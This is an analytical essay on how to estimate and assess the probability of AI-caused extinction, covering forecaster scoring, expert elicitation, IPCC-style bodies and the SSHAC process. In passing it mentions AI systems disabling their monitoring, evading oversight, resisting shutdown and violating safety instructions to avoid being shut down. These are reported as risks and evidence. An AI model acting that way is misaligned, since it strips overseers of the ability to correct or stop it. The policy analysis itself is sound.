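Statisticians usually reject a claim if the observed result would have had a probability below 5% had the claim been true. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject the claim after a run of trials in which nothing happened, we therefore need

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

A claimed 5% takes 59 trials, a claimed 1% takes 299, and a claimed 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, takes 748. Each trial would have to be a separate world going through the century with AI, and we have one. (A single extinction would be enough to reject the 0.4%, but not in time for anyone to publish.)

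Analysts could test forecasters on rare events less drastic than extinction. If someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 299 unrelated events, about three should happen. If none does, the forecaster probably exaggerates small risks. Few people have made that many forecasts of rare events, and a typical panel in Cooke's classical model answers only about ten seed questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the problem is far worse than this. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every smaller risk. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, each would have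 to make about 100 million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, each would need about a trillion. The numbers are so large because the forecasters' methods give different probabilities for only about one event in 100, and the effect on their scores is tiny compared with the effect of luck.

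Much of that difficulty comes from how the test is set up. If both people forecast the same events, luck affects them in nearly the same way, and about 110,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. If the tester also keeps only the events to which neither gives more than 1%, about 1,100 are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary track record is almost useless for judging how someone handles tiny probabilities, but they go too far in calling the exaggeration undetectable, since a test designed for this could detect it. The tester would need about 1,000 rare events and a reason to think that skill in forecasting them carries over to extinction.

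### Seed questions for each link

If analysts split the route to extinction into steps, they can test experts on something closer to what those experts are estimating. Analysts can't write a seed question about extinction itself, but they can write one about the speed of AI progress or the behaviour of governments. Colson and Cooke advise that seed questions should be closely related to the target questions and reflect the fields of the people answering.

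The table lists one proposed question for each of several disciplines in the illustrative chain. Experts would give three percentiles for each question, as in any classical-model study.

| Discipline | Possible seed question | Relevance to its link |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | What percentage of an unpublished set of software tasks will a company's next model complete? | High for the next few years, much lower for 2100 |
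| AI safety | In how many of 1,000 test runs will a model that nobody has yet tested try to disable its monitoring? | Medium: the right behaviour, in a system too weak to get far with it |
| Computer security | How many AI-related break-ins will a named public database record next quarter? | Low to medium: the count depends on who reports |
| Political science (laws) | Across 20 countries, what was the median number of days between the proposal and adoption of a law on a given new technology? | Low: years of routine politics, when the link allows a month |
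| Political science (crises) | In a little-known past emergency, how many days after the first warning did each of 15 governments act? | Medium: the right timescale, with no intelligent opponent |
| Virology | What percentage of people in an unfinished blood survey will have antibodies to a new strain? | Medium: natural spread, not a designed attack |
| Power engineering | In an outage still under investigation, how many customers had no electricity after 72 hours? | Medium for a regional failure, low for a global one |
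| Agricultural science | How far did harvests fall in each district during a past drought, according to unpublished records? | Low: outside help was available |

Benchmark results are the easiest seed questions to write because new ones appear constantly and the answers are numbers. But they may measure something much narrower than the link covers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters had collectively put the probability at 96%, but the question defines intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think it means little for policy.

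Experts could be tested on how well they predict counts of AI incidents, such as break-ins by AI systems. These incidents are much closer to the feared event than exam scores are, but the count depends on how many companies disclose them. An expert could predict it well by knowing the reporting rules and nothing about AI. The analysts would do better to ask experts to predict results on a fixed set of tests, run the same way on each new model.

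Past crises are hard to use as test questions for experts. A political scientist already knows how the Cuban missile crisis ended, so the questions have to come from obscure episodes or unpublished details. A panel could learn from such questions how often governments manage to get through a crisis, but the sample can't include extinction, because someone had to survive each crisis to record it.

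Analysts have scored experts on human conflict before. Cooke's list of classical-model studies since 2006 includes one on political violence (15 experts and 21 seed questions), one on geopolitics (9 experts and 16 questions) and one on terrorism (7 experts and 10 questions). Another asked 12 experts about the doses at which biological weapons harm people. So analysts can write such questions, but that doesn't show that experts who answer them well would also answer well about an AI attacker.

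A mixed panel needs a separate set of seed questions for each discipline. If virologists and power engineers sit on the same panel and most of the seed questions concern viruses, the virologists will probably get most of the weight, even on questions about electricity. Ten questions for each of the eight rows above would make 80, which is a lot of work but far less than the nuclear accident study took.

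### What a good score leaves untested

Seed questions in the classical model ask for quantities, whereas a link in a chain needs the probability of an event. Cooke (2016), writing for the American research institute Resources for the Future, says that the study of expert judgment has two branches. In science and engineering, analysts ask about ten carefully chosen experts for uncertain quantities. In psychology, researchers ask large numbers of people for the probabilities of newsworthy events, and can collect years of results on each person. A study of AI extinction would ask a small panel, as in science and engineering, for the probability of an event, as in psychology.

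Analysts can partly close this gap by turning the event into a quantity. They can ask how many people an engineered disease would kill, rather than whether it would kill a tenth of humanity, and read the probability off the upper end of each expert's distribution. The seed questions, however, don't test the upper end of those distributions.

Suppose two experts have equally good scores, and both give a 5% chance that a certain kind of attack would kill more than 1 million people. The first thinks that each tenfold increase in deaths is ten times less likely, and the second thinks that it is three times less likely. Their probabilities of more than 1 billion deaths are

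5% / 10³ = 0.005% and 5% / 3³ ≈ 0.19%

The second is 37 times the first. But the two experts could have given identical percentiles on every question, in which case no number of seed questions would distinguish them. The accuracy score measures how often the true value exceeds the 95th percentile, but not by how much.

Experts can also learn the range of a known quantity. Someone who studies power cuts has seen hundreds of them and knows roughly how long a bad one lasts. They may be well calibrated because of this experience, but they have no similar experience of a global blackout maintained by an AI system.

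Lorenz and Fritz found a mild version of this problem in their simulated expert panels, which predicted AI systems' scores on security benchmarks. On one benchmark, CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden score was higher than every score the panel had seen. The panels were language models and the error was modest, but people could easily make the same mistake when estimating a future AI system's abilities, which always means going beyond the observed range.

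### From today's ice to sea level in 2100

There is limited evidence on whether skill at one kind of question transfers to another. Colson and Cooke's advice against almanac questions is based on a study by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988). That study supports using seed questions from the relevant field, but it can't show whether performance on questions about this year predicts performance on questions about the end of the century.

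Studies of melting ice sheets have come closest to making that leap. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, invited 26 specialists in 2010, of whom 14 took part, and repeated the survey with 13 of them in 2012. The main questions were about how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would be raising sea level in 2100. Bamber and Aspinall weighted each expert's answers by their performance on four seed questions with known answers, and write that they would have liked more seed questions.

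The 2012 answers gave a median contribution of 29 centimetres by 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84. The distributions from the two surveys were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.988, even though some experts said they had changed their minds. This shows that the procedure gives stable results when the same people are surveyed two years apart. It can't show that the results are right, since a group can make the same mistake twice.

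The weights made a large difference to another question, whether the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend or natural variation. With equal weights, the experts' combined probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both surveys. With performance weights, which were based on four seed questions, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran a larger study for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). It used 16 seed questions and 22 experts, who attended two-day workshops in the United States and Britain. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024) reprints one of the target questions, about how many millimetres snowfall, melting and the discharge of ice from Greenland would each contribute to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C.

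| Warming by 2100 | Year | Median rise from ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2050 | 10 cm | 27 cm |
| 2°C | 2100 | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 2050 | 12 cm | 38 cm |
| 5°C | 2100 | 51 cm | 178 cm |
| 5°C | 2200 | 130 cm | 750 cm |

Bamber and colleagues compare weighting experts to the way climate scientists weight their models by how well they reproduce 20th-century temperatures. The analogy is fair, and both methods share the weakness of testing only against the past. Bamber and colleagues think the very high figures reflect the experts' belief that warming could trigger instabilities in the ice. Knowing how much ice Greenland lost last year is a poor test of whether someone is right about an instability that hasn't started. So even here, where the seed and target questions concern the same ice, the seed questions are least useful for checking judgments about the most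 dangerous outcomes.

Experts in the study also assessed such outcomes directly, by estimating how likely one process was to exceed its 95th percentile if another had exceeded its own. Ordinary measures of dependence don't capture this, because two quantities can be nearly unrelated in normal conditions and still go to extremes together. Including dependence raised the estimates by about 15%. An AI study would need to include the same question about its links, but would have no data to check the answers against.

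Cooke writes for Resources for the Future that testing the experts calmed a healthy suspicion among scientists, and that *Nature Climate Change* chose the 2013 paper as one of ten highlights from its first five years. He is hardly neutral, but the reception suggests that seed questions can make an estimate easier to defend decades before anyone knows whether they made it more accurate. By 2050, tide gauges and satellites will show whether the early figures were reasonable, and analysts can revise the later ones. Estimates of AI extinction can't be partly checked in this way unless they include intermediate steps that people can observe.

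### Did the better forecasters worry more?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a more direct test, because the same people answered short-term questions and estimated the risk of extinction. If the people who were most accurate on the short-term questions had also been the most worried about extinction, or the least, that would have been some evidence about whose extinction estimates to trust.

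By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

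If the calculation included all 169 participants, a correlation had to exceed about 0.15 to be significant, so the test could have missed a weak relationship. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation towards zero. But there is no sign of a relationship strong enough to justify choosing between 3% and 0.38% based on track records.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But individual participants did no better than two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

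This makes the scores hard to use as evidence about extinction. Over three years, "nothing much will change" is a very good forecast, but a person who applied the same assumption to 2100 would put the risk near zero. Sceptics and worried experts disagree about whether that assumption still works when AI is advancing quickly, and a scoring system that rewards it can't settle the disagreement.

The picture changes if we look only at AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened.

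| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If we treat the four outcomes as independent and multiply each column, the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. An analyst who used these as the only seed questions would have given nearly all the weight to the group with the higher extinction estimate. But the outcomes aren't independent, because someone who expected language models to improve slowly got all four wrong for the same reason. If we count them as one outcome measured four times, the evidence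 favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The experts' advantage may not come from knowing more about AI, either. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in the technology they study, and AI happened to progress quickly. On green technology, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

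So the choice of seed questions can decide which group an analyst believes. For the first link in the chain, AI capability, the relevant results are those on AI questions, which give the experts a modest advantage. Those results don't show which group better understands governments or diseases. More questions will have answers in 2030, including how many international health emergencies cause at least 10,000 deaths each, which both groups expected to be about two. The 2030 results will also show whether skill over eight years is related to views about extinction, though the extinction forecasts cover a further seven decades.

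### The case for giving these numbers no weight in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of the probability of AI extinction. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and all three fail in this case.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

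Alternatively, the forecaster can calculate the probability from a trusted theory, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory, because the unknowns are about technology and how people govern it, and no known law relates the number of small AI accidents to the probability of extinction.

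That leaves personal judgment backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor compare relying on it to believing a brilliant election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe the forecaster, because skill at predicting elections gives no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings. The tournament results, published a year after their essay, fit this argument well.

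The tournament's organisers had no outcomes to score forecasts against, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. The method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another's answers. More effort may not help when there is little evidence to find, and participants in a second tournament could copy the first one's published medians.

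Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion also depends on their view that governments must be able to explain to the public any probability they act on. They apply this view to rules against releasing AI models openly, which would burden identifiable people now to reduce a speculative risk later.

Practitioners of expert elicitation limit the questions they consider suitable for it. Colson and Cooke report Cooke and Goossens's view that experts' judgments are worth eliciting only if their field has relevant scientific expertise and related measurements. Their example of an unsuitable question is the behaviour of a god. Their example of an ideal one is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which could be measured in principle and for which data from other animals may exist.

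The links fall at different points between these examples. The question of how capable next year's AI systems will be is close to the toxicity question. Whether a much more capable system would defy its operators is somewhat further away, though experts can study today's models as toxicologists study laboratory animals. Whether a system could outwit every human institution is uncomfortably close to the question about the god.

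Granger Morgan, an engineer who has studied expert judgment for decades, also worries that on some topics no expert knows enough to make informed predictions (*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, 2014). Citing him, Colson and Cooke say that predictive expertise may be lacking when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. At least three of the five links in the illustrative chain depend on what companies, governments or an AI system choose to do.

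This doubt seems too sweeping for short periods, since superforecasters earned their name by predicting geopolitical events. It is much stronger for forecasts to 2100, partly because people react to forecasts. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader points out that we can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, then estimate how much deflection would reduce it. Nobody can define a similar "no precautions" baseline for AI, because people build it and making it controllable is part of making it useful.

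The ice-sheet study suggests a partial remedy. It gave the experts fixed amounts of warming, so they didn't have to predict how much coal people would burn. An AI study could ask for the probability of each later link twice, first assuming that governments require certain safeguards and then assuming that they don't. Ministers who will help make that decision don't need a political scientist to forecast it.

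### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that refusing to state a probability doesn't stop a government from acting on one. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that the government values at $100 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, it is worth buying if

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $20 billion

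that is, if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. A government that turns the safeguard down because of its cost is behaving as if the probability were lower. It may never have discussed the number, in which case nobody has had a chance to question it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Where such policies exist, nobody has to agree on a probability. But another reader of the essay asks why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. A government that adopts only measures that would be worthwhile without any risk is in effect treating the probability as close to zero when it decides on all the others. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgment about the probabilities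 they consider unknowable.

They also argue that published estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible. Their other argument, that scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to report the high end of an uncertain range, is weaker. As they note, the best strategy for someone unsure of the probability is to report the mean of the range, which is also the right figure for a single overall probability. They leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they say, the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a reasonable rule for legislators, but it isn't evidence about whether 3% is too high.

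Every decision implies some probability, but that doesn't make experts' numbers better than a minister's guess. In the lecture slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. For AI, this would mean spending money on tests of how systems behave, and on studies of how diseases and blackouts spread, before paying a panel to guess the results.

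Checking individual links gives the experts' numbers some support, but more for some links than for others. In the illustrative chain, the probability of extinction was 0.48%, with the capability link at 0.8. Varying that link from 0.7 to 0.9 moves the total from 0.42% to 0.54%. The last link, from mass death to extinction, ranged from 0.01 to 0.19, which moves the total from 0.05% to 0.91%. These numbers are invented, but real ones would probably follow the same pattern, because a system's abilities are much easier to measure than humanity's chances after a collapse. Even a perfect set of seed questions on AI progress would then remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

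Failed checks are more informative than passed ones. If a security panel can't predict next quarter's break-ins, readers have good reason to distrust its estimate for an AI attacker, but a correct prediction wouldn't show that the estimate is reliable. The analysts should therefore publish the seed results for each link next to its estimate and mark the links for which they found no relevant questions.

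## What could an assessment body modelled on the IPCC add?

An assessment body reviews evidence others have published. It doesn't interview experts for their probabilities or score the experts, so it can't supply estimates missing from a chain of steps leading to AI catastrophe. But it can tell governments which existing estimates deserve trust, with more authority than the researchers who produced them.

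The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known assessment body. Two United Nations agencies set it up in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and volunteer scientists write its reports.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments first agree on an outline. They and some observer organisations then nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists the governments elect, chooses among the nominees based on their expertise and to get a mix of regions and scientific views.

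IPCC authors write a first draft, which outside experts review. Experts and governments review the second draft, and governments then comment on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. Review editors for each chapter check that the authors have dealt with every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and received 78,007 comments, about 330 for each author.

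Finally, government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. Delegates can ask for different wording, but the authors can refuse a change that the chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text.

Even this much checking does not catch every error. The IPCC's 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that came from a campaign group's report and had no scientific basis. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010. Critics could trace the mistake because the chapter cited its source, but they could not trace a percentage from an anonymous questionnaire in the same way.

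### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use two separate scales, set out in a guidance note by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). The first, the likelihood scale, gives fixed meanings to words.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
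| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The second scale, confidence, runs from very low to very high and describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among scientists (low, medium or high), then combine the two. A 1% probability based on decades of measurements and a 1% probability based on a guess would get the same likelihood term but very different confidence terms. None of the AI surveys makes this distinction, although a minister who hears "3%" needs to know how well supported that figure is.

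The IPCC's likelihood scale is too coarse for extinction. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1%, so it would apply to both the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament and a chance of one in a billion, and would probably reassure people about both. With 8 billion people at risk, the expected loss is about 30 million lives at 0.38% and eight lives at one in a billion. An AI body would have to publish numbers or add terms for probabilities of one in 1,000 and below.

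Numerical probabilities would help readers understand the body's judgements. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that they read the probability terms as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even with the definitions available. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced this misreading.

### What happened to the ice-sheet estimates

Under the 2010 guidance, IPCC authors can base a likelihood statement on expert elicitation, statistics or models. But the IPCC doesn't run elicitations, so they can only use ones that others have carried out and published.

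In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, a range that left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because the published models couldn't represent it. The IPCC said so in its summary, but the range was easier to quote than the caveat. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) argued that governments also needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities that a consensus tends to exclude. Michael Oppenheimer later helped to run the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation.

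In 2021 the IPCC assessed that study and produced two sets of sea-level projections. For very high emissions, the main set gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, with medium confidence. The other set includes the elicitation and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, and its range reaches 1.60 metres, with low confidence. In its summary for policymakers, the IPCC says it can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

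This was a sensible compromise. The elicited figures didn't alter the main projection, but someone designing a sea wall could find them and see how far to trust them. It also suggests that the IPCC's approach would be unlikely to give an elicited probability of AI extinction more than low confidence. The ice-sheet specialists had decades of measurements and had been through a formal scoring procedure, and their judgment about 2100 still went into the low-confidence set.

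IPCC authors also use judgment to assign likelihoods. In 2013, they took a range that covered 90% of climate-model results for future temperature and called it only "likely", which allows up to a 34% chance that the truth lies outside it. They were probably right to distrust the models, but they reached this estimate through group discussion and left no record of what each of them would have said alone. An assessment body that produced a probability of AI extinction in the same way would give readers less evidence of its experts' individual judgments than a Delphi panel would.

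### The International AI Safety Report

Two bodies now do something like the IPCC's work for AI. The older one grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Its latest report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, and no government approves the text line by line.

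The International AI Safety Reports describe the conditions under which loss of control might happen instead of estimating its probability. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the argument that AI systems might escape anyone's control if they became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The report cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of this vary widely. According to the first full edition, published in January 2025, some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe.

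The list of authors helps to explain the wording. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think governments should disregard all such percentages. These three won't all sign a sentence that contains a number. "Vary widely" describes the disagreement accurately, but it doesn't show whether the experts range from 1% to 5% or from 0.01% to 90%, or how many hold each view. The surveys and tournaments, despite their faults, supply that information.

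### The UN panel

The second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly established in August 2025. The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). They serve three-year terms, The Standard reports. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

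The members took up their posts in February 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) press release. At the launch, Ressa said the panel had written the preliminary version in about a month and a half.

The haste shows in places. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on economics gives the comparison year as 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States. The mistake does little harm, and a single round of outside review would probably have caught it.

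The panel has no scales for likelihood or confidence. It writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems get more freedom to act, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. It supports these statements with laboratory evidence, such as systems that violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But the statements could all be true whether the probability of catastrophe were 0.01% or 50%. For example, a risk that rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 has grown significantly.

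Neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report gives its own probability of extinction, though the UN panel does use an elicited forecast on another subject. To illustrate how much AI might raise productivity in the United States, it cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters gave a median of about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI progresses rapidly. It sets this beside published forecasts that range from less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It also reports that the forecasters in the exercise disagree mainly about how the economy would respond to AI, since most of their disagreement persists when they assume the same pace of AI progress.

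The panel could have treated catastrophe in the same way. The 2022 tournament's estimates had been public for almost three years, and they show how far experts and superforecasters disagree about AI extinction. An assessment needs published probabilities to draw on, but publication doesn't guarantee that they will be included.

The panel also doesn't set out the disagreement over loss of control, although its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its list of areas where science can't yet draw confident conclusions includes productivity, jobs, biological weapons and energy use, but not loss of control. The panel offers the list only as examples, so the omission doesn't mean its members consider the matter settled. Bengio was franker about the uncertainty at the launch. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that some researchers think AI progress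 has reached a plateau, though he sees no evidence of one, and that people at AI companies talk of AI outdoing human AI researchers within two years. He said he was agnostic himself.

The two bodies aren't independent of each other, either. At least four members of the UN panel, including Bengio, also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the panel cites that report for several of its claims about alignment and evaluation. When both warn about loss of control, governments have somewhat more evidence than one assessment would give them, but much less than two independent assessments would.

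### What consensus does to a probability

The National reports Ressa as saying that the panel required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. She told journalists that what they were getting was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". With 40 people from different backgrounds, she explained, the group moves towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. (The printed disclaimer is weaker. It says that no member has to endorse every point.)

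When experts must all agree on a statement about a probability, the lowest estimate limits how strong a warning they can give, and the highest limits how strong a reassurance. The five experts in the pooling example answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The strongest warning all five can sign is "at least 0.1%", and the strongest reassurance is "at most 50%". If the rule allows one dissenter on each statement, these become "at least 1%" and "at most 20%". A reader could not infer the experts' mean of 15.2% from either pair of statements.

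So consensus removes confident reassurance as well as alarm, but in practice the loss of alarm probably matters more. A report that omits a danger makes the danger seem small, as the 2007 sea-level range did.

The rule gives more weight to the statements that pass it. Forty scientists, including some from the United States, China and Russia, broadly agreed that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI don't exist. This is harder to dismiss as the view of one country, company or movement, whereas people can dismiss a survey of machine-learning authors as the worries of one profession. Some of the agreement may reflect pressure to agree, as in a Delphi panel, and the group hasn't published individual views that would let anyone check.

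### A process that must produce numbers

Assessment bodies can stop at "views vary widely" because governments will accept that from them, but an engineer who has to decide how strong to make a reactor building needs a more definite answer. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore relies on the SSHAC process, which turns scientific disagreement into a probability distribution. The process is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which designed it in the 1990s.

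The committee's task was to resolve a disagreement between two large studies from the 1980s. The studies, one by a government laboratory and one by the electricity industry, had estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their average estimates for the same sites were far apart, so the Commission's 1990 reactor-risk study had to report its earthquake results twice. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that much of the gap came from how the studies had used their experts, not from seismology. One expert's unusual model of ground shaking had dominated the averages in the laboratory's study, while the two studies' medians were much closer together.

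The committee's main remedy was to give people different roles. A proponent argues for a particular interpretation, usually their own. An evaluator considers all the interpretations, including ones they dislike, and decides how much weight each deserves. Resource experts supply data without arguing for anything. The same person can be a proponent and an evaluator at different times, but has to say which role they are taking.

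A full study usually has three workshops. In the first, participants identify the most important questions and the available data. In the second, proponents present their interpretations and cross-examine one another while the evaluators listen and ask questions. The evaluators then build a model with a weighted branch for each interpretation. In the third, the evaluators see how their choices affect the result and defend the weights. A separate review panel attends throughout and reports on whether the evaluators considered every credible view and justified how they treated each one.

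The aim, in wording the Commission adopted in 2012, is to represent "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range includes unlikely interpretations that a competent scientist could defend. Participants need to agree that the distribution fairly represents what the evidence allows, but they don't need to reach consensus on the centre, body or range.

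Suppose that evaluators used this approach for one link in the illustrative AI chain, whether a highly capable system defies its operators. After hearing the proponents, they might settle on three interpretations:

| Interpretation | Probability of defiance | Weight | Resulting chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tends to produce systems that seek power | 0.7 | 30% | 0.67% |
| It sometimes does, and developers catch many cases | 0.3 | 40% | 0.29% |
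| Defiance is a laboratory curiosity that developers will fix | 0.02 | 30% | 0.02% |

The last column keeps the other four links at their earlier values. The weighted average is 0.32%, but a minister would learn more from the table, which shows that the evaluators gave equal and substantial weight to a view on which the danger is tiny and one on which it is more than 30 times as great. A consensus summary of the same discussion would be that experts' views vary widely.

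The process has produced estimates that regulators use. A study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States took more than three years, and the Commission had plants in that region use it to reassess their hazards after the Fukushima disaster. Nobody can check an estimate of the shaking that a site should experience once in 10,000 years, so the study's authority comes from its procedure, as would the authority of a similar study of AI.

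It has also had failures. A study for the proposed nuclear-waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had to consider annual probabilities as low as one in 100 million, where its results implied shaking that many seismologists thought physically impossible. The distributions had no upper limit, so their extreme tails came from the mathematics and not from anything the experts knew. In Switzerland, Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for a nuclear plant, argued in 2005 that a similar study had exaggerated the hazard. He had an interest in the answer, but the Swiss operators later paid for a long follow-up study, so the first one hadn't settled the dispute.

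It would be much harder to say which interpretations are "technically defensible" for AI than for earthquakes. In seismology, an evaluator can reject a model that contradicts shared physics or the earthquake catalogue. In AI, an evaluator who thinks loss of control is science fiction could give it no weight, and one who thinks it almost inevitable could give the sceptics no weight, without either contradicting a measurement. Neutral evaluators may also be scarce, since many people who know the subject well have already argued for one side in public. And because the process doesn't score evaluators on questions with known answers, reviewers can check whether the weights are well reasoned but not whether they are accurate.

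Even so, separating the people who argue from the people who judge would be easy to copy. The UN panel could invite Hinton and Narayanan to argue in front of members, who would have to write down how much weight each case deserved and why.

### Governments and the wording

The most common complaint about the IPCC is that diplomats edit its summaries. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared their implications for climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the underlying report, where ministers were less likely to see them. Governments would probably try to remove a probability of extinction too, particularly those of countries whose companies build the most advanced AI.

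Neither AI body faces this problem, because no government approves their texts, which was a deliberate choice. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the UN panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. Bengio said at the launch that people who had seen the political wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. A separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, handles policy.

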